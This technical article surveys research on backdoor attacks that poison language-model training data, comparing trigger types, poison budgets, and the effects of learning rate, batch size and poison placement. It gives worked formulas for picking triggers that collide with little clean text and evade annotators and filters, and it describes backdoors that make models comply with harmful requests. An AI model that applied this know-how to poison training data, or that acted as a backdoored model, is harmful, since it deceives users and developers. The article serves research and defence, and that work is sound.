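# How trigger design and target behaviour set the cost of a backdoor

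## What a backdoor is and how its cost is counted

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model learns in training and shows only when a particular signal, the trigger, appears in its input. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. An attacker plants a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants. The number of examples needed depends on the trigger, the behaviour and, more than you would expect from published figures, the settings of the training run.

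A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training compares the model's predictions on a batch of examples with the text that actually follows, then shifts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Each shift is called a gradient step, and the learning rate scales its size. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, uses a corpus of billions of tokens or more, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then uses a far smaller collection, often questions with good answers, to turn the text predictor into an assistant or adapt it to a particular task.

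Attackers can poison either the pretraining data or the fine-tuning data. Anthropic points out that anyone can put up a web page that ends up in a pretraining corpus. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that attackers could infiltrate these contractors, but add that researchers know less about how practical this is.

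### The parts of a backdoor

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant to answer general-knowledge questions in English, and an attacker wants it to answer in German whenever a question ends with the made-up word "velmorin". The word is the trigger, and answering in German is the target behaviour. A poisoned sample is a training example that combines the two, such as a question about the height of Mont Blanc that ends with "velmorin", followed by a correct answer in German. A contrast example is a question of the same kind without the word, followed by an answer in English. A model trained only on German answers would learn to answer in German whether or not the trigger was present. Adding contrast examples lets it learn to switch languages based on the trigger, because the word is the only thing that distinguishes the two kinds of question.

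"Velmorin" is a fixed-string trigger, meaning a particular token, word or phrase. The attacker could instead have used a structural trigger, which is a grammatical template, such as any question that opens with a conditional clause, whatever its words. A stylistic trigger is a manner of writing, such as biblical or poetic style. A semantic trigger is what the input is about. If it were gardening, the model would answer every question on gardening in German, however the user phrased it.

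Many older experiments poisoned classifiers, which label text rather than generate it. The target behaviour in these experiments is a fixed label, such as "positive" for any film review that contains the trigger. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker puts the wrong label on the poisoned reviews. In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct, so the attacker can only choose and word the texts.

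### Scoring a backdoor

The experimenters test whether the German backdoor took hold by asking the model 200 questions kept out of training, each in three versions: with "velmorin", without it, and with a near miss such as "velmarin". The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered questions on which the target behaviour appears. If the model answers 170 of the 200 triggered questions in German, the ASR is 85%. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions that the model answers normally, here in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for the near-miss questions.

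The near-trigger score detects a fault that the other two scores miss. A model that switches to German at any strange word would have a perfect ASR and very likely perfect clean accuracy, since ordinary questions seldom contain strange words. Souly and colleagues saw at least a mild form of this when they trained partly pretrained models on poisoned batches. Clean accuracy did not change, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, then recovered quickly once training continued on clean text.

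An ASR also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each request. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained small models to operate a computer's command line and planted a backdoor that makes them issue one fixed command. They sampled 32 responses to each test request. If a request counts as a success when at least one of the 32 responses contains the command, their 4-billion-parameter models have an average ASR of 92.7%. If every response counts separately, the same models have an average ASR of 50.9%. Anyone comparing either figure with another paper's ASR needs to know which counting method it uses.

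The poison budget is the smallest number of poisoned samples that reaches a stated ASR, so a budget for 50% is a different quantity from a budget for 95%. Nobody tests every number of samples, so a published budget is a range. In their pretraining runs, where the target behaviour was gibberish, Souly and colleagues tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents. The runs with 100 failed and those with 250 worked, which puts the budget above 100 and no higher than 250. They scored those runs by how improbable the output text became, so their result has to be converted before it can be compared with budgets based on ASR. Chance adds further uncertainty. Hu and colleagues ran one recipe three times at 1.7 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes such things as the order of the data, and the final ASRs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

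### Count and rate

Researchers report poisoning budgets either as the number of poisoned samples or as a poisoning rate, which is the poisoned share of all training samples or tokens. Converting between the two requires the length of a poisoned document and the size of the corpus, which papers do not always report.

The gibberish documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for matching data to model size. That comes to about 260 billion tokens for their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, and 12 billion for their smallest, which has 600 million. The same 250 documents therefore make up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest's, a difference of more than a factor of 20. The table also converts a fixed rate into a number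 of documents of the same average length.

| Corpus | 250 documents as a rate | A rate of 0.001% in documents | A rate of 0.1% in documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 71 | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 1,550 | about 155,000 |

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues found that the success of a backdoor attack depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their rate. A budget published only as a rate is therefore hard to compare with others, because the same percentage can mean a few dozen documents in one corpus and more than a thousand in another.

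The 0.001% column is included because slides by Vassilev on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology give roughly that share of the data as the amount an attacker must poison to induce failures, without a document count. For the gibberish backdoor, 0.001% of the small corpus is 71 documents, which is too few, since 100 failed. In the large corpus, the same share is about six times as many documents as needed. The 0.1% column is the share that earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker could poison. For the large corpus, the attacker would have to produce about 155,000 documents and get them all collected.

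Souly and colleagues tested the German backdoor on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They used fine-tuning sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, and in all three the backdoor passed 80% ASR at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

They also fitted curves to their results. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that they fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests at a trigger, the fit is

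$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{b}}$$

where *n* is the size of the fine-tuning set and *b* the number of poisoned samples. As *b* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the size of the set stops mattering. Solving for an ASR of 80% gives about 30 poisoned samples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000, so a hundred times more data costs the attacker some four extra samples. That is the sense of "near-constant". The shape of the curve deserves more trust than its level, though. The corresponding formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, with the coefficients as printed, crosses 80% at 32 to 37 samples where the actual runs needed 50 to 90, probably because the paper rounds one coefficient to a single digit. Souly and colleagues themselves warn that many other formulas would fit the same points.

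Other groups have seen the same pattern. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that, in models that match images to captions, attack success stayed almost flat as the training set shrank from three million examples, with one exception at the smallest amount of poison. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs and again found that the number of poisoned examples was decisive. Near the threshold, the result also depended on the random seed, and the clean examples kept the backdoor specific to its trigger. Anthropic, describing its work with Souly's team, says it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for models well above 13 billion parameters and for more complex behaviours.

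Counting documents also has a weakness, because documents differ in length, so a useful report gives the number of tokens as well. The lowest rate that Hu and colleagues tried was 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token corpus, which is 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, or about 200 tokens per document. The 250 gibberish documents contained 420,000 tokens. The two attacks are therefore nearly the same size in tokens, even though one used ten times as many documents as the other. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who was sure of getting a single page into a corpus could always make that page longer.

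Poisoning rates are still useful in some cases. Within a single dataset, a rate and a count carry the same information, so *SoK* (2023), a comparison of triggers for image classifiers, could sensibly poison 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% of each dataset and compare triggers inside it. Across datasets of different sizes, though, "1%" means different numbers of poisoned examples. The rate is also the natural measure when the attacker wants a generally worse model, with no trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of ε. A plausible reason for the difference from backdoors is that general damage has to compete with everything the clean text teaches, while clean text that never contains "velmorin" does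 little to contradict a rule about it.

### How training settings move the budget

*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) listed model complexity, as controlled by training settings, among the factors that determine whether a backdoor takes hold, along with the share of poisoned data and the size of the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured the effect of one such setting, the learning rate, in their GPT-3.5-turbo runs. OpenAI's service lets customers scale the learning rate by a multiplier. With 1,000 training examples and everything else fixed, including the trigger and target behaviour, they needed 20 poisoned samples to pass 80% ASR at a multiplier of 16, and 90 at a multiplier of 1. They tested in steps of ten, so each figure could be slightly high. If one paper reported 20 samples for a rare word and another reported 90 for a writing style, the learning rate could account for the whole difference.

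The direction of this effect is expected, because a higher learning rate makes each gradient step larger, which means each poisoned sample moves the model further. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved the same way.

The number of poisoned samples a backdoor needs also depends on how densely they are packed into batches. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, in batches of 1,024 samples, and poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples in each poisoned batch. The denser the batches, the more poisoned samples the model needed before it switched to German. Whether a poisoned batch came at every step or only at every fifth made hardly any difference. They guess that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps that involve poison, so packing 500 poisoned samples into a single step wastes most of them. In another experiment,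 they used fully poisoned batches, and four batches, or about 4,100 samples, were enough for a high ASR. GPT-3.5-turbo needed only 50 to 90 samples with a batch size of one. The models and learning rates differ too, so this is not a clean comparison, but it shows how much two accurate counts for the same target behaviour can differ.

Larger batches can also make an attack less effective by diluting the poisoned samples. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested models that describe code in plain language, raising the batch size from 1 to 32 while holding the poisoning rate at 0.1%. The average ASR fell from above 80% to below 5%. A poisoned sample that gets its own gradient step at batch size 1 usually shares the step with 31 clean samples at batch size 32. Some of the drop may be due to undertraining, because larger batches mean fewer steps for the same data, and the quality of the models'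 normal summaries also fell.

The position of the poison in the training data also matters. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the poison scattered at random, all at the start, or all at the end. Scattering worked best. At a constant learning rate, poison at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 samples, but 20 were too few. When the learning rate fell steadily over the run, poison at the end did much worse, because the steps are tiny by then. Their account of poison at the start is inconsistent. They report in one passage that 20 samples are enough, but write in a figure caption in the same appendix that poison at the start is mostly ineffective. The amount of clean training that follows could partly explain this, because enough of it brought the ASR down to nearly zero. In pretraining, the stage at which the poison appears seems to matter little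 if the learning rate is the same. Pythia models at three points between a quarter of the way through pretraining and the end learned the backdoor from about the same number of poisoned batches.

### A checklist for comparing two budgets

A difference between two budgets tells the reader something about the triggers, or about the target behaviours, only if the experimenters kept the following the same:

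- **The model.** GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned samples than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the same harmful-compliance backdoor, and Souly and colleagues could not establish why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.
- **The learning rate**, including any schedule that lowers it during the run, along with the batch size and the placement of the poison.
- **The contrast examples**, in number and in kind. In the Llama runs every poisoned sample came with one contrast example, so a budget of 50 there really means 50 plus 50.
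- **The success threshold**: the same ASR, from the same number of tries per input, and with near-trigger accuracy high enough that the model is reacting to the trigger and not to anything unusual.
- **The test inputs.** Hu and colleagues tested a rare string inside unrelated command-line tasks and an ordinary file path inside requests to set up software, where fetching and running a script is a natural thing to do. The gap between those two scores mixes the effect of the trigger with the effect of the request.

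## Fixed words and phrases as triggers

A fixed string is the simplest trigger to reason about, because anyone who holds the training data can count how often it occurs. The experiments mostly show that choosing a rare word does not reduce the number of poisoned samples needed to make a trigger work, though the choice of word does affect how reliably the model behaves when the trigger is absent. A rare word might be expected to need fewer samples because a made-up word such as "velmorin" has no other use that could interfere with a backdoor, while "make" turns up in thousands of ordinary sentences. A short calculation supports that expectation.

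### How a string acquires an output

Before poisoning, a model gives almost no probability to a German answer when an English question ends with "velmorin". The first poisoned sample raises that probability a little by changing every parameter that was active on the input, including those that respond to questions in general and to Mont Blanc. A contrast example, which lacks the word, then pushes the shared parameters back towards English but doesn't activate or change those that respond only to "velmorin". After many such steps, mainly the link from the word to German remains.

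Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, put this into symbols with a toy classifier that adds up one weight for each word or phrase in a text. Suppose a poisoned text carries the label "positive". One gradient step then raises the trigger's weight in proportion to

$$x_T\,(1-p)$$

where *x<sub>T</sub>* is the number of times the trigger occurs in the text and *p* is the probability that the classifier already gives to "positive". A single mention in a text that the classifier already rates 92% positive contributes 0.08. Three mentions in a text rated 22% positive contribute 2.34, about 29 times as much, so two poisoned samples can differ greatly in what they teach.

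A text without the trigger has *x<sub>T</sub>* = 0 and leaves the weight unchanged. (In a real network, words share parameters, so long clean training can still weaken a backdoor.) A clean text that contains the trigger and is labelled "negative" lowers the weight in proportion to *x<sub>T</sub>* · *p*.

### Clean collisions

Clean text of this last sort, where the trigger string appears with a normal continuation, is a collision. Suppose the string occurs *N* times in poisoned samples and *c* times in clean ones, once per text, and the model can see nothing else. The upward pushes add up to *N*(1 − *p*) and the downward pushes to *c* · *p*. Training settles where the two are equal:

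$$p = \frac{N}{N+c}$$

An ideal predictor would give the target behaviour a probability equal to the share of the string's occurrences that the behaviour follows. With 250 poisoned samples and no collisions, the target behaviour gets a probability of 100%. With 750 collisions it gets 25%, and with 24,750 it gets 1%. To raise the last case to 50%, the attacker would need 24,750 poisoned samples.

If clean uses of the trigger were the only factor, the number of poisoned examples needed for a common word would grow with the corpus, because ten times more clean text contains ten times more uses of that word. The near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found would then hold only for strings that almost never appear in clean text.

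*The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often various words occur in public collections of chatbot conversations. The table applies the formula to the paper's figures for UltraChat, one of these collections, assuming a fine-tuning set of 10,000 clean conversation rounds and 50 poisoned samples.

| Word | Share of rounds that contain it | Collisions in 10,000 rounds | Ideal probability of the target |
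|---|---|---|---|
| the | 99.5% | 9,953 | 0.5% |
| explain | 5.7% | 567 | 8% |
| python | 0.96% | 96 | 34% |
| dormant | 0.057% | 6 | 90% |
| petrichor | 0.008% | 1 | 98% |

These probabilities differ somewhat from attack success rates, because a model that always picks its most probable continuation can produce the target at a probability of only 34% if the other 66% is spread over hundreds of different normal replies. A larger flaw in the calculation is that it ignores the string's position and the surrounding text, which also affect a language model's prediction. Suppose "make" occurs 24,750 times in the clean data but is the last word of a request in only 10 of those cases. If the attacker always puts it last, the relevant count is 10, and the ideal probability is 250/260, or 96%.

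Phrases work the same way, since "James" and "Bond" are both ordinary names and "James Bond" is much rarer than either. The count that matters is therefore the number of clean occurrences that the model cannot distinguish from the trigger. The other occurrences may even help the attacker. Every clean sentence with "make" in the middle and a normal reply is a contrast example that teaches the model, without the attacker having to supply it, that the word alone is not enough to activate the backdoor.

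### The first fixed-string triggers

Early attacks used both kinds of rare trigger. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, inserted a whole sentence into IMDB film reviews where it fitted the context. Their classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. About 95% of the attacks succeeded at a poisoning rate of 1%. A follow-up, *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020), gives the example "I watched this 3D movie", whose words are all common in film reviews but rarely appear in that exact sequence.

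Kurita, Michel and Neubig instead used meaningless fragments such as "cf" in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020). Inserting one made the model classify a negative review as positive with almost complete confidence. In their attack, the attacker tampers with a model's parameters before other people download and fine-tune it, so its success doesn't show how many poisoned samples "cf" would need in someone else's training data. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), another attack on parameters, found that a single trigger worked less well in long texts such as the IMDB reviews. Repeating the trigger about every ten words made the attack as effective as it was on a dataset of short texts. In terms of the toy classifier, a long review adds many other weights that a single trigger has to outweigh.

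Wan and colleagues extended fixed-phrase triggers to models that follow instructions. They fine-tuned Google's open T5 models on ten tasks with roughly 500 examples each. They spread 20 to 400 poisoned samples over five of those tasks, mostly using "James Bond" as an example of a phrase an attacker might choose. In the dirty-label version, negative texts that mentioned James Bond were labelled "positive". They then tested the models by inserting the name into negative texts from thirteen tasks not used in training. Models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters reached an average misclassification rate of nearly 100%.

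Wan and colleagues write in their abstract that about 100 poisoned samples are enough to give arbitrary phrases a consistent negative polarity, although the polarity experiments they describe make the phrase positive. Training length and model size both matter when comparing this number with others. The model was trained for ten epochs, so it was trained on each poisoned sample ten times. With 100 samples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter model.

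### Rare words against common words

None of this early work compares a rare trigger with a common one under the same conditions, but Tan, Huang and Li (2025) do so in *The 'Sure' Trap*. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In 5 to 250 of these, a harmful request ended with a trigger word and the only answer was "Sure", which was often enough to make the fine-tuned model continue with a harmful reply. An equal number of harmful requests without the trigger were answered with refusals. The triggers were "make", "xylophone" and a rare Chinese character.

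The choice of trigger had a negligible effect on the ASR. The share of triggered requests that the models answered with "Sure" approached 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned samples, and it also did not obviously depend on the trigger. The smaller model's ASR levelled off at around 80% after roughly 50 samples. There was no large gap between "make" and "xylophone", although counting every occurrence of "make" as a collision would predict one.

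The trigger's position is the likely explanation, because Tan and colleagues always put it at the very end of the request, where "make" almost never appears in normal English. They did not test random positions in the sentence, which would separate the effect of a word's overall rarity from the effect of its rarity in a particular position. A common word might well do worse in that test.

The common word did have a drawback. With fewer than about 100 poisoned samples, the rate at which the models answered "Sure" to untriggered requests varied more with "make" than with the rare triggers. Many harmful requests ask how to make something, so many untriggered test requests probably contained the trigger word in the wrong place. A model trained on only a few dozen examples may not yet have learned that the word is a trigger only in the last position.

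The null result on ASR rules out a tenfold difference in how many samples common and rare words need, but not a small difference, such as 45 samples for a common word and 35 for a rare one. Tan and colleagues ran each setting three times and tested 100 requests per run, which leaves a standard error of about 4 points on an ASR of 80%. Above 50 samples, all three triggers had also reached the same ceiling, so those results can't show whether one trigger needs more samples than another.

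Zhang and colleagues varied the trigger word in a different kind of attack, where the trigger appears in the model's own previous reply. A user asks a harmless question that tends to elicit the word, then makes a harmful request, and the backdoored model complies. Each training set had 1,000 examples, of which 50, 100 or 200 were poisoned. Every poisoned example had a matching contrast example with the same question and harmful request, in which the first reply avoided the word and the final reply was a refusal. The main trigger was "dormant", and the alternatives were "innate" and "recessive". The table averages the results over the four models. Clean accuracy here is the share of harmful requests that the model refused after an ordinary first exchange.

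| Trigger | ASR: 50 samples | ASR: 100 | ASR: 200 | Clean accuracy: 50 samples | Clean accuracy: 100 | Clean accuracy: 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dormant | 94.4% | 97.7% | 96.8% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| innate | 100% | 93.8% | 99.0% | 96.3% | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| recessive | 89.8% | 94.3% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 95.0% | 93.5% |

No word consistently needs the fewest samples. Results for a single word also vary erratically with the number of samples. With "innate", the ASR of the Gemma model was 100% at 50 samples, 77% at 100 and 96% at 200. Part of this variation is noise, since the ASR counts only conversations in which the model produced the trigger word, and some settings have only a few dozen of these. All three words are also fairly specialised, so the comparison shows that one uncommon word can replace another, but it doesn't test a common word like "make".

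Clean accuracy was about 3 to 5 points lower for both alternatives than for "dormant" at every budget. As in the work of Tan and colleagues, the choice of word affected the untriggered behaviour more consistently than it affected the ASR. Clean accuracy was also lower at 200 samples than at 50 for all three words, so adding poisoned samples did not make the backdoor more precise, even though each came with a matched contrast example.

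### How much of a phrase the model learns

A model trained on a trigger of two or more words may learn the whole phrase or only parts of it. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the dirty-label set-up of Wan and colleagues on newer models with 2 billion to 3 billion parameters, using 150 poisoned samples for each trigger. They trained Llama 3.2-3B with "James Bond" as the only trigger, then tested it on altered versions of the name.

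| Text inserted at test time | ASR |
|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.8% |
| James and Bond with 1 token between them | 74.3% |
| with 2 tokens between them | 50.0% |
| with 3 tokens between them | 45.1% |
| with 20 tokens between them | 43.7% |
| James alone | 42.7% |
| Bond alone | 40.8% |

The same kind of model misclassified about 20% of test texts that contained "Tom Jerry", a name with no role in the training. Measured from that baseline, an ASR of 43% means that "James" alone raises the misclassification rate about a third as much as the full trigger does. Texts containing both names twenty tokens apart do not score well above texts with either name alone, as they would if the two effects simply added together. The model seems to have learned the adjacent pair as a unit and to respond more weakly to each part.

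Word order also affects the attack success rate (ASR), which was much lower for "Bond James" than for "James Bond". Near misses such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" also scored lower than "James Bond", but high enough to count as partial triggers.

The training data should lead us to expect partial activation. The poisoned samples always contain both names, and Sivapiromrat and colleagues added no contrast examples with only one of them. Rules such as "James", "Bond", "James Bond" and "any name of this sort" therefore fit the poisoned samples almost equally well. A rare phrase helps the attacker because few clean texts contradict the backdoor, but it also means that few clean texts teach the model not to respond to part of the phrase or to similar names.

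Training on several similar phrases makes a backdoor even more likely to respond to part of its trigger. Sivapiromrat and colleagues added triggers such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", whose embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens) are close to those of "James Bond". The ASR of "James" alone rose from 43% to 71%. When "James" and "Bond" were twenty tokens apart, the ASR reached 86%, almost as high as for the intact phrase. When the additional triggers were less similar, the ASR of "James" stayed at 43%, so the increase came from the similarity of the phrases rather than from the extra poisoned data alone.

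Unrelated phrases barely affected one another. "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" had ASRs between 89% and 92% on the Llama model when each was the only trigger, and training all three together changed each ASR by at most 2 points. An attacker who wants three independent triggers apparently needs 150 samples for each, the same number as for a single trigger.

### Words that mean the opposite of the target

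"Velmorin" has no meaning that could conflict with the target behaviour. A harder case is a trigger that already means the opposite of the target behaviour. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, trained models to write short summaries when the instruction began with "Tersely" and long ones when the instruction was to write a verbose summary. The target behaviour was a long summary when the user requested a short one, which costs the user more because providers charge for each output token.

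They poisoned 2% of the short-summary examples, or about 23 of the 1,129 training cases in their legal collection. For some models the trigger was the neutral word "seriously", placed before the usual instruction, and for others it was "Briefly" in place of "Tersely". The table gives the length of each model's triggered summaries as a percentage of the length of its "Tersely" summaries.

| Trigger | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
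|---|---|---|
| seriously | 673% | 681% |
| Briefly | 679% | 713% |

The contrary meaning of "Briefly" evidently did not prevent the backdoor at this poisoning rate, but it may have increased the number of poisoned samples needed. Li and colleagues tested only one rate, and both triggers had probably reached their maximum effect, because the long reference summaries were only about five times as long as the short ones. Runs with 5 or 10 poisoned samples might show a difference between the triggers.

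The backdoor succeeded easily partly because every clean request for a short summary used the word "Tersely". No clean fine-tuning examples conflicted with the trigger "Briefly", so the backdoor only had to override what the model had learned about the word in pretraining. Even that resistance was weaker than one might expect, since models fine-tuned on clean data already wrote noticeably longer summaries for synonyms of "tersely" than for "Tersely" itself.

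The trigger word's meaning affected its precision. The backdoor spread from "Briefly" to words such as "succinctly", "compactly" and "shortly", and the summaries were almost as long as those the model wrote when asked for a verbose one. This is the same ambiguity as with "James Bond", but between words of similar meaning. The poisoned samples included no examples in which "succinctly" still produced a short text. The training data did contain over a thousand clean examples for "Tersely", and on that word the backdoored Qwen models wrote only 7% to 9% more than clean ones.

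### Triggers with several keys

An attacker can use common words as a trigger that ordinary users will almost never set off by requiring several words, or keys, in the same request. If each of two words occurs in 1% of requests, independently of the other, both occur in 0.01%.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, built triggers of this kind by placing one key in the instruction and another in the text the instruction refers to. For a task that labels the emotion in a message, the keys were "instantly" and "frankly", and the target was the label "joy". Training only on the complete trigger risks the fault seen with "James Bond", where the model responds to a single key. Huang and colleagues therefore added contrast examples, which they call negative samples, that contain an incomplete or misplaced trigger and keep the normal output.

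The number of kinds needed grows quickly. With *n* keys, each tied to its own part of the prompt, the incomplete combinations that still contain at least one key number

$$2^n - 2$$

which is 2 for two keys, 6 for three and 14 for four. Even that is too few when a key can turn up in any part of the prompt. With just two keys, Huang and colleagues used seven kinds of negative sample for text tasks: each key alone in its proper place, each alone in the wrong place, both in the instruction, both in the text, and both present but swapped.

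By default, they made each of the seven sets as large as the set of fully triggered samples. Their best-known result, on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, used 480 fully triggered samples, equal to 3% of a 16,000-message training set. At the default ratio, the negative samples add another 3,360. The ASR was 100%, and incomplete triggers set off the backdoor in less than 2.06% of tests.

By this count, seven-eighths of the inserted data went into making the trigger precise. This matters little for the attacker Huang and colleagues assume, who trains the whole model and then releases it, because adding examples takes almost no extra effort. It matters much more for an attacker who has to secretly insert each example into another company's data, and would need to insert 3,840 instead of 480. The negative samples are easier to hide, though, because their outputs are correct and only the stray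 key words look odd.

Some keys are also easier for a model to learn than others. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), Wen, Russinovich and colleagues combined "cf" at the start of the input with a minimum input length. Their training set covered all four combinations of the two conditions, with the malicious output only where both held. The model could still rely mainly on the word, because a distinctive token is easier to learn than a length. They had to choose training examples near the length boundary to make the model learn both conditions. Covering every combination is therefore not always enough, and the harder key may need additional examples.

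### When ordinary text sets off the trigger

Even a perfectly learned trigger misfires if ordinary text contains it. The false activation rate is roughly the trigger's frequency in normal use multiplied by the ASR. A backdoor on "explain" with an ASR near 100% would change the model's behaviour in about one in 18 UltraChat rounds, and routine testing would reveal it almost at once.

"Dormant" is far safer for the attacker, but its frequency depends on who is using the model. Zhang and colleagues found it in about 200 rounds per million in one collection of conversations, 570 in UltraChat and 1,930 in WildChat. They rejected rarer words such as "petrichor" because models seldom use them when answering harmless questions. Their backdoor also needs a harmful request after the trigger, so most chance occurrences of the word don't activate it. When a normal question followed the word, the models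 replied without harmful content in at least 97% of tests.

Standard test sets are too small to measure rates like these. If 200 clean inputs produce no false activations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, many times the frequency of "dormant". A published clean accuracy of 100% is therefore weak evidence of how often a trigger will activate the backdoor by accident over a million conversations. Counting the trigger string in a large sample of real text is more informative, as long as the count includes the fragments and synonyms that also activate the backdoor.

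An attacker who plans to type the trigger personally wants low false activation, and so benefits from a string that nobody else uses. Wan and colleagues consider a different attacker, who wants a model to misjudge whatever people write about a politician or a film character. That attack depends on unsuspecting users supplying the trigger, and so does the attack on summary length. The spread from "Briefly" to its synonyms helps such an attacker, because about 23 poisoned samples on one word also cover several others.

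## Sentence structure and writing style as triggers

A trigger can also be the sentence structure or writing style of a whole text, so that no single word reveals it. When every poisoned sample must have a correct label, a distinctive style needs fewer poisoned samples than an inserted word does. Published experiments that allowed false labels reveal little about how many samples each kind of trigger needs, because they used so many that every kind worked. Most of this evidence dates from 2021 to 2023 and comes from small classifiers such as BERT, a Google model with 110 million parameters.

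The toy classifier that adds up one weight per word shows how a model can learn a trigger like this. Suppose a style has *m* tell-tale features, such as "thee", "lo" and "hath" in biblical English, and each appears independently in a share *q* of the texts written in that style. A poisoned sample raises only the weights of the features it contains, and a test text benefits only from the features it shares with that sample. On average the two share

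$$m\,q^2$$

features. An inserted word scores 1, because every poisoned sample and every triggered test text contains it. A style with 40 features, each in 20% of texts, scores 1.6, so the classifier learns it faster than a word. If a sloppy rewriter halves *q* to 10%, the score drops to 0.4 and the attacker needs about four times as many samples.

### A rare grammatical template

Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used sentence structure as the trigger. They parsed every sentence in the training data and reduced each one to a template, meaning the order of its main parts. They then picked the template that was rarest in the data they wanted to poison, out of the twenty most common in the training data of SCPN, a paraphrasing model. This template consists of a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject and a verb phrase, so "The film bored me" would become something like "When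 I saw the film, it bored me."

Qi and colleagues used SCPN to rewrite a random share of the training texts into this template. They discarded paraphrases with repeated words and those that a language model rated as very improbable, then gave the rest the target label, such as "positive" for film reviews. The attacker later triggers the backdoor by rewriting the test text in the same way.

The seven poisoned examples printed in the paper open with only five different words ("when", "as", "that", "because" and "if"), so a classifier could detect the trigger fairly well from the first word and the comma, without learning the sentence structure. The template is rare in these datasets, but many ordinary English sentences begin with "when", and a backdoored model would presumably misfire on many of them. A clean test set drawn from the same film reviews can't reveal these errors.

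### A borrowed style

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, restyled sentences with STRAP, which paraphrases a sentence into neutral English and then passes the result to a second model trained to write in one style. They tried biblical English, Shakespeare, romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets. To choose among them, they trained the victim model to distinguish original texts from restyled ones, and picked biblical English because the model distinguished it most accurately.

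They also trained the victim model on a second task, which was to say whether each sample was poisoned. An attacker who can only supply data can't add this task, but leaving it out made little difference, lowering the ASR on film reviews from 94.7% to 92.2%. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes a stronger intervention of this kind, which trains parts of the model to concentrate on the trigger. Across ten attacks on BERT, it raised the ASR at almost all the poisoning rates Lyu tried.

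The table gives the ASR on BERT in the two 2021 papers.

| Experiment | Inserted rare words | Inserted sentence | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, film reviews | 100% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Structure, offensive posts | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Structure, news topics | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Style, film reviews | 100% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Style, hate speech | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.7% |
| Style, news topics | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97.6% |

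Rewriting text makes the trigger harder to detect than inserting words or a sentence. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned film reviews with 160 clean ones and asked annotators to find the poisoned ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect detection, the annotators scored 73 for inserted words, 87 for an inserted sentence and 10 for the structural template. A defence that deletes out-of-place words cut the ASR of inserted words from 100% to 40% but left that of the structural trigger at 98%.

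### Why high poisoning rates say little about cost

The attackers used a poisoning rate of 20% for the structural backdoor on BERT, or about 1,384 samples for the film reviews, 2,383 for the offensive posts and 21,600 for the news articles. They used 30% when they expected someone to fine-tune BERT again on clean data.

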